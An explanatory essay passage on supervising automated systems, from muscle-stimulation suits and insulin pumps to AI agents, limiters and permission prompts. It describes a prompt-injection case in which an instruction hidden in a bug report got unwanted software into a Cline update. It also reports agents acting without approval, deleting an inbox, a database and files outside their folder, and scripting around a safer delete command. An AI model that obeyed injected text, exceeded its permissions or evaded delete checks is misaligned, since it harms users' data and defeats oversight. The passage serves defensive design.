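In the Chicago study, participants succeeded if they finished the task, however many wrong movements came first. Across the six tasks, each participant used the "repeat" command an average of 15.3 times, "repeat a step" 7.3 times and "slow down" 2.6 times. Sometimes they repeated a movement because it seemed wrong. That is a sensible way to understand an instruction, but it means going through the wrong movement again. This is harmless with a disposable camera, but with a mitre saw, one of the tools in the team's earlier paper test, even the first wrong movement might cause a serious injury.

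People sometimes repeated commands for reasons other than confusion. One participant opened the window, closed it and asked for the movement again, apparently out of curiosity. The researchers found no significant relationship between how many commands people used and how well they understood a task, but the paper gives a p-value of 4.42, which is impossible because a p-value can't exceed 1.

The researchers calibrated the stimulation to be painless, and nobody had to stop a dangerous movement. The paper mentions that participants could say "EMS stop" when they detected an error, "as we observed in the user study", but it doesn't report how often they did so or how long the stops took. Any measured time would also have included the experimenter's reaction, since the experimenter had to hear the command and press a key. The study is good evidence that alert young adults can use an imperfect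 set of movements, but it doesn't show whether they could have stopped a movement before it hurt them.

Errors may well be easier to notice through the body. One participant said that the "body's intuitions help notice errors right away", whereas text has to be read and sometimes checked. The study can't confirm this because no group received the same errors as text or speech.

### Why watching is hard

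The participants also had good reason to pay attention, because five of their six tasks began with an error and they had to say aloud what they were thinking. A good product would make far fewer mistakes, so its users would be less ready for them.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to supervise automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. If the machine decides faster than the person can, or takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Operators also lose the skill to do the job themselves because they seldom practise it, yet they need that skill in the most difficult situations.

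Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees normal readings until the machine can no longer compensate. The insulin pump with a false sensor is a similar case, because a steadier display gives the wearer less reason to check.

Even motivated people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

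Suppose an AI agent makes one serious mistake in every 500 actions and each action takes ten seconds. A person watching it would see a mistake about every 83 minutes, long after their attention had started to fade. If the agent made only one mistake in 5,000 actions, the gap would be almost 14 hours. The better agent is safer overall, but its user is less likely to catch any given mistake.

People can also stop watching because they find that it makes no difference. In the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, three of the 12 participants lost interest during the trials in which the stimulator pressed for them regardless. One said, "I just stopped paying attention". This happened within 20 trials, each lasting a few seconds.

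### What drivers can do in the time available

Researchers have measured these effects most thoroughly in cars. In a typical takeover study, the driver reads or watches a video while a simulated car drives itself. An alarm signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time the response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

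Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent or if they had already done so in the same experiment. The effect of earlier takeovers is another reason to be careful with the Chicago results, where errors came in quick succession.

Without urgency, some people take much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers resumed control at their own pace, taking between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers may not be in full control even after they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled.

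These figures are several years old, though the cars have changed more since then than the people have. People would probably take longer to stop an AI agent or a muscle stimulator, because the drivers had an alarm, and an agent deleting the wrong folder doesn't sound one. Even if the developer with the junctions had needed only 2.7 seconds, the drivers' average, he would still have lost about 1,260 files.

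People can be looking straight at a hazard and still fail to step in when an automated system doesn't respond to it. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane, and the automation didn't respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object with their eyes on it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and used reminders to keep people watching the road. Many of these drivers apparently saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

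These drivers had little trouble noticing the wrong action, but they were slow to decide what to do because they had to conclude that the machine was wrong before acting. Somebody wearing a muscle stimulator could have the same difficulty. They are relying on it to guide them in opening the window, so an odd movement might be a mistake or might be how the window opens. Asking for approval before the movement gives them longer to think, but it helps little if they approve prompts out of habit.

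### The feeling of being in control

Unlike a driver, an operator whose body is being moved can use how the movement feels as a cue. *Sense of agency* is the feeling of causing one's own actions. People have it when they reach for a cup and the arm seems to move because they meant it to, but not when a doctor taps their knee and the leg moves.

A common explanation for how people recognize their own actions is that the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and compares the prediction with what happens. The movement feels like one's own if the two match and externally caused if they don't. *A Comprehensive Survey of Electrical Stimulation Haptic Feedback in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) cites an EMS study that fits this explanation. People attributed stimulated actions to themselves when the actions matched their expectations, and to an outside source when they didn't.

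The simpler of the two main ways to measure sense of agency is to ask people about it. After each press, Tanaka and colleagues asked participants "How much did you feel that you are in control of your action?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (complete). Jarrod Knibbe's complaint that people can't really answer such questions applies here too.

The other method, intentional binding, uses people's judgement of time. *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) describes an experiment in which participants pressed a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, then used a clock to report when each happened. When people pressed the key voluntarily, they judged the press and the tone to be closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the two events seemed further apart. Measuring binding avoids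 asking people about a vague feeling, but researchers disagree about whether it measures agency or just the belief that one event caused the other. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* applies both methods to EMS.

Neither method measures control itself, and the feeling doesn't decide who is legally responsible for the result.

### Timing the stimulation to feel voluntary

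Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) can make people react faster, but they then usually feel that the machine made the movement. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, looked for a timing that would avoid this. They stimulated the muscle 160 milliseconds after a visual signal, early enough to speed up reactions by 80 milliseconds. In a second experiment, this timing gave participants a significantly stronger sense of agency than the timing EMS devices normally use. When the person and the machine made the same movement, the person felt that they had started it.

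They were partly right, because they did intend to move. But the stimulator moved them 80 milliseconds before they would have moved on their own, so their feeling of having started the movement was not reliable evidence that they had.

Tanaka and colleagues describe the practical limits of this method. The researcher has to calibrate the timing for each person, and it then stays fixed. If the task becomes a little harder, so that people have to press only for a particular colour, they need longer to decide. The same stimulation then arrives too early, and their sense of agency falls. More seriously, the stimulator can't detect whether the person has decided to move at all.

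*Whose touch is this?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2021) separates outcomes by whether the person and the stimulator each choose correctly between left and right. If they choose the same direction, they succeed or fail jointly. If they choose different directions, the stimulator overrides the person, forcing them to succeed when it is right and to fail when it is wrong. Forced failure is the dangerous case, but forced success is also an override, and someone who is repeatedly forced to succeed may not want to object.

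### Waiting for the user's own muscle signal

Tanaka and colleagues built Myo Action, a device that stimulates a muscle only after the person has begun to use it. Electrodes on the forearm pick up the muscle's electrical activity, which starts tens of milliseconds before the finger moves. The device responds within about 0.3 milliseconds with a 40-millisecond burst of stimulation to the same muscle.

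Electrical stimulation can speed up a movement that is already starting because it activates small, slow muscle fibres and large, fast ones at once, so force builds up faster. The body normally recruits the small, slow fibres first, which allows fine control of force. An earlier study that the paper cites measured a delay of 22.8 milliseconds between electrical activity and force in voluntary contractions, compared with 9.7 milliseconds in stimulated ones.

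In the simple task with only a green light, Myo Action reduced the average reaction time from 199 to 175 milliseconds. The task with red and green lights compared it with stimulation on every trial:

| | Myo Action | Stimulation on every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time on green | 242 ms | 232 ms |
| Sense of agency on green (1–7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Sense of agency on red (1–7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |

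Without stimulation, the same people had averaged 258 milliseconds in practice. Myo Action therefore sped people up by ten milliseconds less than it could have, but they could keep still when they wanted to. That seems a very good trade, even for someone playing a fast video game.

Participants still responded wrongly on about one trial in nine, which the paper attributes to the device firing when it shouldn't. That explanation implies that nearly all the mistakes came on red lights. If so, people pressed wrongly on up to a fifth of the red lights. Wearers can switch off the muscle sensing with a touch button, which may reduce accidental stimulation when they are moving about.

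Myo Action avoids a race between person and machine by triggering the device only after the person's muscles become active. But muscle activity is a limited form of consent. A twitch can trigger the device, and someone who starts to press and then changes their mind is still pushed in that direction. The researchers tested a simple two-finger press and have not characterised movements that use several muscles.

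The method also helps only with actions people already know how to start. Ho and colleagues' suit is for people who don't know how the window opens. They won't produce the muscle signal for turning the handle upwards until the suit shows them the movement, so the suit can't wait for that signal. A device could perhaps combine the two approaches by gently demonstrating the movement, then assisting only if the wearer begins to repeat it.

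### Does a movement that feels like one's own get past more easily?

A device that feels natural is more pleasant to use. But if people notice that a movement isn't their own because it feels different from what they expected, a device designed to avoid that mismatch might also remove the warning. They would then be slower to reject a wrong movement, or might not reject it at all.

Some observations support this. When the stimulator fired on every trial, six of Tanaka and colleagues' 12 participants said they were confused about whether they or the machine had started the movement. In the Chicago study, several people found reasons for movements that had none. One decided that the meaningless elbow movements were "trying to let me look through this window", meaning the camera's viewfinder, and another thought they were for checking something. These participants clearly knew that the machine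 was moving them, but they treated an error as a sensible part of the plan.

When the stimulator made participants in the red-light trials press against their intention, they rated their sense of agency 1.5 out of 7, close to the minimum, and easily recognised that the press wasn't theirs. This suggests that a person who has firmly decided not to move will probably notice being moved, however well the stimulation is timed. The risk of not noticing seems greater for someone who has agreed to follow the machine and has no particular movement in mind.

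Neither experiment tests the worry directly. Tanaka and colleagues measured agency but not rejection times, because participants could no longer reject a press once their finger had pressed the sensor. Participants with Myo Action felt more in control and made fewer wrong presses because the device mostly kept still on red lights, not because they were better at opposing it. Ho and colleagues recorded how people dealt with errors but didn't ask about sense of agency or time their reactions.

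A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could vary the timing of the stimulation so that the same slow arm movement felt more or less like the wearer's own. On a few unpredictable trials, they would send the arm the wrong way and measure when the opposing muscle first became active. The movement would have to last a second or two, because a 53-millisecond press is too short for even the quickest person to resist.

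The size of the effect would matter as much as its existence. If a stronger sense of agency delayed people by a tenth of a second, that would use up 5% of the two seconds in the hot-pan example, which would matter only if they barely had time to react anyway. If it led one person in ten to accept the wrong movement, a faster stop control wouldn't help those people because they would never use it.

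## What happens when someone other than the operator controls the device?

Many devices accept commands from people other than the operator. A carer can use a separate handset to give an insulin dose, a clinician can change the current in a brain implant, and a manufacturer can replace the software overnight. Intruders may be able to use the same connections. The operator has to cope with another person's decisions as well as the machine's errors, and may not know that anyone else was involved.

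### Intruders and insulin pumps

In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a stranger near certain Medtronic insulin pumps could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings, making them deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with an update, so it offered people other models. The FDA estimated that 4,000 Americans were using the affected pumps, according to RAPS. It knew of no patient who had been harmed.

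Medtronic had already begun recalling more than 1,100 remote controls for its pumps in August 2018. MedTech Dive (2019) reported that the FDA put that recall in its most serious class in November 2019, although again no injuries were known. Medtronic had distributed the remotes since 1999, so a weakness in a medical device can persist for many years.

A larger warning followed in September 2022. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed 600 Series Insulin Pump Systems* (2022) covers 399,651 pumps with a weakness in how their parts communicate. Intruders could misuse the Remote Bolus feature, which lets a separate device trigger an insulin dose. It was on by default, so Medtronic told customers to switch it off even if they had never used it. According to Reuters' *FDA warns of cybersecurity risk with certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2022), an intruder could gain access while the pump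 was pairing with another component, but the FDA knew of no reports of this happening.

These weaknesses are confirmed but have no known victims. By contrast, *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries linked to an ordinary malfunction in one pump model. A few attacks could have been mistaken for ordinary faults, but the 2019 attack required someone nearby with a reason to hurt that particular person, and it may well never have been carried out.

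According to both notices, wearers should watch for alarms and immediately cancel any dose they didn't start. This is sensible advice, but a sleeping wearer may not be able to follow it. The 2022 notice adds that wearers should refuse remote requests that neither they nor their "care partner" made, which requires them to keep track of what the care partner is doing.

Researchers have shown that other implants have similar weaknesses. *The IoT Within Us*, a blog post by the software security company Black Duck, lists a 2008 experiment in which researchers standing very close to a defibrillator made it send potentially fatal shocks. Hijacking muscle stimulation is only conjecture so far. New Atlas' *AI suit teaches you new skills by taking control of your muscles* raises the possibility that someone could "in theory" hijack the Chicago suit, but the suit is a laboratory prototype and nobody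 has reported doing so.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can sometimes use prompt injection to steer an AI agent without breaking into the device. The agent's language model receives the operator's request together with whatever the agent has opened, such as an email, a web page or a file. The model has no fully reliable way to tell which of those words are instructions from the operator. If a stranger's email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it.

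Krebs on Security describes a case from January 2026 involving Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its makers used a second AI system to sort incoming bug reports, and an attacker hid an instruction in one of them. By also exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got unwanted software into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox, on thousands of systems with full access to each machine. The security firm grith.ai pointed out that each developer had given authority to Cline, which passed it to an agent the developer "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". It is unclear whether those copies damaged anything, but the developers had lost control over what could access their machines.

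Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests security systems by trying to break into them, found that hundreds of OpenClaw users had left the agent's control page open to the internet. According to O'Reilly, an intruder could read months of private messages and change the agent's replies before the owner saw them. Even an owner who checked the screen carefully would then see a false record, so watching the agent and interrupting it, already hard with an accurate display, would be close to useless.

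Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. A device that moves someone's body may be vulnerable if it just takes in words from strangers and controls an actuator. Limiting the agent's permissions can reduce the damage, but it doesn't make the model any better at recognising who gave an instruction.

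A sign or sticker could also carry an instruction, because vision-language models can read print in a photo. The Chicago suit takes a new photo after each movement instruction, so it could pick up such text halfway through a task. Its joint rules would allow any ordinary movement, even one chosen by a stranger. Every step of such an attack is already possible, but there seems to be no recorded case of printed text steering a person's muscles, so it remains speculation.

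### A bionic eye without a manufacturer

Manufacturers can take a device away from its wearer without sending it any command. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant made by Second Sight. A camera on a pair of glasses captured video, a processing unit reduced it to a pattern of 60 points, and the implant stimulated the retina with that pattern. Terry Byland, who has one, could make out people's arm movements and the white lines of a crosswalk. The system used no generative AI, but it depended on its maker as an AI wearable would.

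*Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes how that support ended. In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it was discontinuing the implant but the level of support would not change. In March 2020, it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff, more than 80 of 108 people according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. It didn't tell the users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, found out when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job.

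Most of the consequences came later, when something broke or a doctor needed information about the implant. One man's processing unit shattered in November 2020, and he had to find a refurbished replacement through other people. Doerr's doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, but Doerr couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe with the implant. Nobody could repair the part inside the eye. The company had some spare glasses and processing units, but it told users about them only after Strickland and Harris started asking questions.

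When the company collapsed, users lost the chance of a repair, the promised upgrades and access to the people who knew how the device worked. No one switched these implants off remotely, and some kept working for years. Others had failed for ordinary reasons while the company was still healthy. Barbara Campbell's stopped in a New York subway station in 2013 and never worked again.

Second Sight then merged with a drug-implant company, whose chief executive promised to try to do what was ethically right for existing users but called the company's past "simply not relevant to the new future". Its vision business became Cortigent. According to Neurotech Reports, Cortigent had no operating revenue, and its auditors doubted whether it could stay in business. Cortigent has since agreed to a deal with ClearOne, which had already sold its own operating business. Cortigent also inherited Orion, an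 implant placed on the brain. Three of the six people who received one asked to have it removed, according to MedTech Dive.

The ethicist Margaret McLean argues in Upworthy Science that companies like Second Sight owe their customers more support than other consumer businesses do. That seems right, since nobody can replace an eye implant as easily as a phone. But a company with no money can't provide that support. Byland himself thought that Second Sight's engineers had tried their best until the funding ran out. A promise of lifetime support therefore needs funding that will remain if the company fails, or at least spare parts and technical documents that somebody else can use.

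### A refused repair

Michael Straight, a former jockey, lost the use of his legs in a racing accident in 2009. He took a ReWalk exoskeleton home in 2015 and walked about a thousand steps in it two or three times a week. In June 2024 the watch that controls the exoskeleton stopped working because of a fault in a small part connecting the watch to its battery. The manufacturer, now called Lifeward, refused to repair the watch because the exoskeleton was more than five years old.

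He told the Sun Journal that it was "like being paralyzed all over again". The exoskeleton had also reduced his leg spasms and helped regulate his bowel and bladder. He spent three months asking for help, left several messages that nobody returned, and tried to find the part himself. After a local television station ran a story about him, Lifeward's chief executive, Larry Jasinski, quickly apologised and sent a replacement watch overnight.

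Jasinski's defence was that the FDA had approved the exoskeletons for five years of use. A company has good reason to be careful with old motors and joints that hold a person upright. But he accepted that this repair was minor and wouldn't materially affect the machine's structure, so an age limit was a poor way to decide whether to do it. The outcome helped Straight but left the rule unchanged, and another owner with the same fault might not get television coverage. Lifeward's newer models cost about $100,000.

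Updates can cause harm too. The Tandem phone app that drained insulin pump batteries was an update from the manufacturer, and the injuries linked to it are much stronger evidence of danger than any of the hacking notices. A device that relies on a commercial AI model also depends on the company that supplies the model. If that company withdrew or altered the model, the same electrodes on a person's arm might produce different movements than they did the day before. Mueller and colleagues warn that dependence on cloud services can make it unclear who is responsible for maintenance and updates.

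### Employers

Mueller and colleagues discuss a research system that makes people take breaks from typing by moving their hands away from the keyboard. They imagine an employer overriding the breaks to meet a deadline, or workers feeling pressure to switch the system off, though nobody has reported either.

In this example, the worker may want the machine to have authority because it protects them from their habit of working too long. The employer's override removes that protection. In other cases, somebody might instead feel obliged to wear an exoskeleton in order to work longer hours. The employer doesn't need technical access to the device in either case, because a manager who can set targets can influence when the worker presses the button.

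This pressure has a precedent, though it involved monitoring rather than movement. In 2018, teachers in West Virginia objected to a health insurance programme that expected them to track their activity, for example with a fitness wristband, or pay more. The state backed down and made the programme voluntary. The teachers succeeded by protesting together, which is harder for a single warehouse worker on a short contract.

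Mueller and colleagues suggest a kill switch on every such device as a relatively easy first step. A switch helps when the machine makes a mistake, but it does much less for a worker who will lose pay for using it, so workplace devices also need a rule against penalizing workers who stop them. Mueller and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments could misuse devices designed to prevent violence. That is speculation too, though electronic tags already track offenders.

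### Carers and clinicians

Many wearers want someone else to have access. A parent may need to set a young child's insulin dose, and a patient with a brain stimulator needs help choosing the thresholds for their beta activity. The difficulty comes when the wearer and the other person disagree.

Clinicians know more about the risks, but Mueller and colleagues point out that a physiotherapist intervenes only intermittently, while the person and the device interact from moment to moment. If the therapist sets an exoskeleton to give less help each week, that may aid recovery but leave the patient stranded on a bad day. They also ask what should happen if someone requests help with walking but the system is set to make them walk unaided to manage their weight. A teenager might refuse to wear a gait-correcting exoskeleton at school because of the stigma, even if their doctor thinks their posture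 needs correcting.

A competent adult should be able to refuse or reduce the device's action, as they can refuse other treatment, but that doesn't mean they can demand more of it. A clinician who thinks a higher current is dangerous should be free to set an upper limit, and the patient can choose within it. When the patient is a child, or an adult who can't make the decision, someone else has to choose, but the patient's objections still matter and a painful movement should still stop.

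Brain stimulation can make this much harder because it may affect the judgement of the person deciding. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he got into financial trouble. Turning it down restored his judgement but left him bedridden. His doctors asked him which he preferred while the stimulation was reduced, when they considered him competent, and he chose to have it turned back up and live in a psychiatric hospital. Many people would have chosen differently for him. Asking him when he could weigh both options was probably the fairest procedure available, and the case suggests settling such questions in advance where possible.

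### When outside access is worth having

Shutting everyone else out would also be dangerous. The Medtronic pumps from the 2019 notice had a permanent weakness because the company couldn't update them. In 2017, the FDA approved a software fix for 465,000 implanted pacemakers with security flaws, according to Black Duck. Patients received it at a clinic, where staff could help if something went wrong. AHA's *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices* reports that some chip makers released patches when researchers found flaws in Bluetooth chips used in pacemakers and glucose monitors.

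The other good reason to let someone else control a device is to rescue its user. Suppose a man's glucose falls overnight until he is too confused to use his insulin pump. His partner in another city, alerted by phone, could remotely suspend the insulin and call an ambulance. Suspending the pump couldn't undo the doses already delivered, but it would prevent more.

Each connection that makes this possible gives an intruder another way in. John Riggi, a cybersecurity adviser quoted by the American Hospital Association (AHA), says the same of connected medical devices in general, though he thinks they improve patients' outcomes. The cases above suggest some conditions for accepting the risk in return for the benefits.

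| Who has access | Reasonable use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Carer | Suspend insulin in an emergency | The wearer agrees beforehand; permission to suspend doesn't include permission to dose; an alarm sounds if delivery stays off |
| Clinician | Adjust settings within agreed limits | The wearer sees each change, can refuse it and can return to the last safe setting |
| Manufacturer | Fix faults and security flaws | No update while the device is moving or supporting someone; a way back to the old version; basic functions work without the company's servers |
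| Employer | Fit and maintain equipment | No live control of the body; no penalty for stopping or taking it off |

Every device that someone else can control needs a record of who changed what, and O'Reilly's finding about altered replies is why the person making a change must not be able to edit that record. Remote features should also be off until the wearer turns them on, so that people who never use a feature aren't exposed to its flaws. Remote Bolus is not set up this way.

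Consent and security can still conflict if a wearer refuses an urgent fix, perhaps because the last update caused trouble. Forcing the update would certainly override the wearer's decision in order to prevent an intrusion that might never happen. For an insulin pump, a better option is to switch off the wireless functions that contain the flaw and leave insulin delivery running. The wearer would lose the remote features, including a partner's ability to help from another city, until they accepted the fix or changed devices.

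## What limits and approvals should come before the AI acts?

Limits on an AI protect people even when the operator is asleep, distracted or too slow to react. For example, an agent's password might open only one folder, or a stimulator might be unable to deliver more than a set current. Switching off an insulin pump's remote features works the same way, because it protects even a wearer who would never notice an intruder. Nobody could have reacted in time to the request that wiped the PocketOS database, but the request would have failed if the token had only allowed changes to web domains.

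An instruction to the model is a much weaker safeguard. Summer Yue's request that her agent wait for her approval was only text, so the agent could act without that approval. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for AI agents, notes that the software around the model enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions. A model may also take an action it can recognise as harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on web tasks, such as bookings, where a fact about somebody involved made the action harmful. Even when that fact was on the booking form, the agents took the harmful action in 39% to 63% of cases.

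### Caps between the model and the muscle

A muscle stimulator or exoskeleton can have a limiter between the model and the actuator. The limiter is a small program or circuit that compares each command with fixed limits, then passes, reduces, delays or refuses it. Because the model can't change these limits, the limiter works the same whether a bad command comes from a misread photo, a software bug or a stranger's instruction on a sticker.

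Electrical current is the easiest to cap, because a circuit can make it physically impossible to exceed the limit. Capping duration takes only a timer. Capping force is harder, because the cap's accuracy depends on how well the device is calibrated to the wearer.

Limits on speed and range of motion need a motion sensor, and they must allow for the limb moving briefly after the current stops. If a wrist turns at 60 degrees per second and takes a tenth of a second to stop, it travels another 6 degrees, so a 40-degree limit has to trigger at 34 degrees. On an exoskeleton, a metal stop can block the joint at the chosen angle even if the software crashes.

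In the Chicago suit, Ho and colleagues calibrate the strength, pulse length and duration of the stimulation for each wearer. As an invented example, suppose a similar device limits one person's right wrist to 12 milliamps, 40 degrees of bend and two seconds of stimulation, with a second of rest between contractions. The wearer has allowed it to move only the right arm.

| Command from the model | What the limiter does |
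|---|---|
| Bend the right wrist 20 degrees at 9 mA for one second | Passes it |
| Make the same bend at 18 mA | Reduces the current to 12 mA |
| Repeat the bend 0.3 seconds after the last one | Delays it by 0.7 seconds |
| Bend the right wrist 70 degrees | Refuses it |
| Turn the neck 10 degrees | Refuses it, because the wearer allowed only the right arm |
| Bend the right wrist 20 degrees at 9 mA, next to a saw blade | Passes it |

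The neck command shows why a list of permitted body parts is useful. A table of human joint limits would allow a 10-degree turn of the neck, even though pitting an avocado doesn't require one.

Reducing a command isn't always safer than blocking it. If the model commands a ten-second grip on a hot pan and the limiter cuts it to two, the hand may drop the pan in mid-air. When a partial movement would be more dangerous than none, the limiter should block the whole command before the movement starts.

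Caps on older devices limit some errors but miss others. An upper limit on the current kept the error from escalating indefinitely in the brain stimulators that mistook movement for a symptom. Insulin pumps commonly let the user set a maximum bolus. A maximum of 5 units would have blocked the 20 units that the Omnipod app could produce from an entry of ".20", but it would have allowed the 2 units from ".2", which was ten times the intended dose.

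The cap limits how much harm the device can do, but the wearer may still be unable to resist stimulation that stays under the cap, as Tanaka and colleagues' finger-press experiment showed.

It also matters where the software stores a limit. The joint table in the Chicago suit is a fixed rule. A wearer can also add personal settings by voice, such as "my right hand has a weak grasp", but the system saves these in the model's prompt. The model will probably account for the weak grasp, but nothing forces it to, so a wearer with a fragile wrist would be better off with a lower number in the limiter.

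### Keeping an agent away from what it could destroy

On a computer, a narrow permission is the equivalent of a cap on current. An agent that sorts mail can have permission to read and label messages but not to delete them. A stricter limit is to run the agent in an isolated environment that doesn't contain the user's real files. Microsoft advises running computer-use agents in trusted, isolated environments, partly because hidden instructions on a web page might take them over.

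*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of deployed agents, describes how Claude Code limits what its agent can do. The agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. An optional sandbox also isolates the agent's commands from other files and the network. This can protect the user's files and also save them effort, because the agent can work with fewer permission prompts inside those boundaries.

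The people who wrote the material an agent is working on also shouldn't be able to loosen the agent's limits. For example, a project downloaded from the internet can include a settings file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), that file can't turn on the mode that skips permission checks or the mode that leaves approvals to a model. The user has to turn on either mode elsewhere.

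Suppose someone wants an agent to remove duplicates from 20,000 family photos. The agent runs under its own account, which can write only to the photo folder and has no network access. The storage system keeps every deleted file for 30 days and pauses after 200 deletions until the user confirms. A nightly backup goes to a separate service whose password the agent doesn't have.

| The agent's action | What happens |
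|---|---|
| Compare the photos and list duplicates | Allowed |
| Delete 150 duplicates | Delayed: the files disappear from view but remain recoverable for 30 days |
| Delete 15,000 photos | Reduced: the first 200 go into the 30-day store and the rest wait for the user |
| Follow a junction and delete files outside the folder | Refused: the account has no right to change them |
| Empty the 30-day store or erase the backup | Refused |
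| Delete 150 photos that only look like duplicates | Delayed, like any other deletion |

The storage system itself needs to enforce the delay, because an agent can get around a safer delete command by writing a script that deletes files some other way, as the one that followed the junctions did. The check also has to use each file's real location, because a junction can make a file appear to be somewhere else.

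Backups are meant for the last action in the table. The user has 30 days to notice that a photo is missing, and after that needs a backup that still has an old enough version. A nightly copy that only mirrors the folder would have lost the photo on the first night.

Another approach is to run a command provisionally and check its effects before making them permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approval for coding agents, uses this approach in its test set-up. If the approver blocks a command, the system rolls it back and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. This works well for files because the approver can judge what a command did instead of guessing from its text. But rollback can't recall a sent email, and it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the deletion happened on another company's servers.

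### A permitted movement can still be the wrong one

The 20-degree bend next to the saw blade passes every check in the first example because its current, range and duration are all normal, and the device doesn't measure how close the blade is. On a computer, an agent allowed to send one email a day can likewise send a confidential file to the wrong person.

Designers could make the limits depend on the surroundings. A suit might drop to a current too weak to move the arm whenever its camera detects a blade. But the camera and model may not recognise a blade that the photo cuts off. A list of objects known to be harmless would be safer, because the device would stay at the weak setting for anything it couldn't identify. However, this would also restrict help with unfamiliar objects, which is the help people most want.

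Limits also make an agent less useful more generally. Yue wanted an agent that could eventually clear her inbox, which it couldn't do if it could never delete or archive anything. If a task requires a dangerous permission, somebody has to decide when the agent may use it.

### Asking before the body moves

The Chicago suit summarizes aloud what it will move and waits for the wearer to confirm before it stimulates any muscle. For the tilt-turn window, it announces, "I will move fingers and arm", and the wearer replies, "EMS, continue".

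That summary gives the wearer time to put down a knife or refuse, but it leaves out which arm will move, in which direction and how hard. Ho and colleagues later simulated errors in which the suit turned the wearer's neck or shook the wrong hand. A wearer would probably notice the first error if the summary announced it, but might miss the second unless the summary named the side. And a wearer who doesn't know that a pill bottle needs a push can't tell when the plan leaves it out.

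The wearer can also choose among three stimulation strengths by voice. "Actuate" uses the strongest stimulation the wearer accepted during calibration. "Nudge" uses a medium intensity. "Tactile" is too weak to make a muscle contract, so the wearer only feels a tingle where the movement would be. The suit can also use weak stimulation to preview a movement, either by moving the wearer very slightly or by producing only the tingle.

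A preview through the skin could solve part of the problem with a spoken preview, because a tingle in the left arm shows which arm is meant without words. It also leaves all the authority with the wearer. Of the three settings, only "tactile" seems defensible when a hand is near a blade.

Nobody has shown that these previews prevent mistakes. Ho and colleagues ran their user study at the "actuate" setting and without the spoken preview, so it did not test the safeguard meant to catch a wrong movement before it happens.

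The suit's long wait between photo and movement is another weakness. An approval should expire if the hands or the object have changed since the photo. The wearer should also hear how many times the suit may repeat a movement.

### What people do with permission prompts

Users of Anthropic's computer agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

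A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If five prompts in a thousand are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user could refuse those five and 25 others and still approve 97%. The important measure is whether users refuse the dangerous prompts.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, a user would catch, on average, fewer than one of the five dangerous prompts in the example above. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

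The company also ran the same commands through its "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and the testers caught six that it had let through. Requiring both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, which is very little added protection for the attention required of 1,053 people.

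These are Anthropic's own figures, published to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so they may well have been less careful than a developer working on a live database. But real users' habits point in the same direction. People who get too many prompts stop reading them and also remove the limits. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of the active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything.

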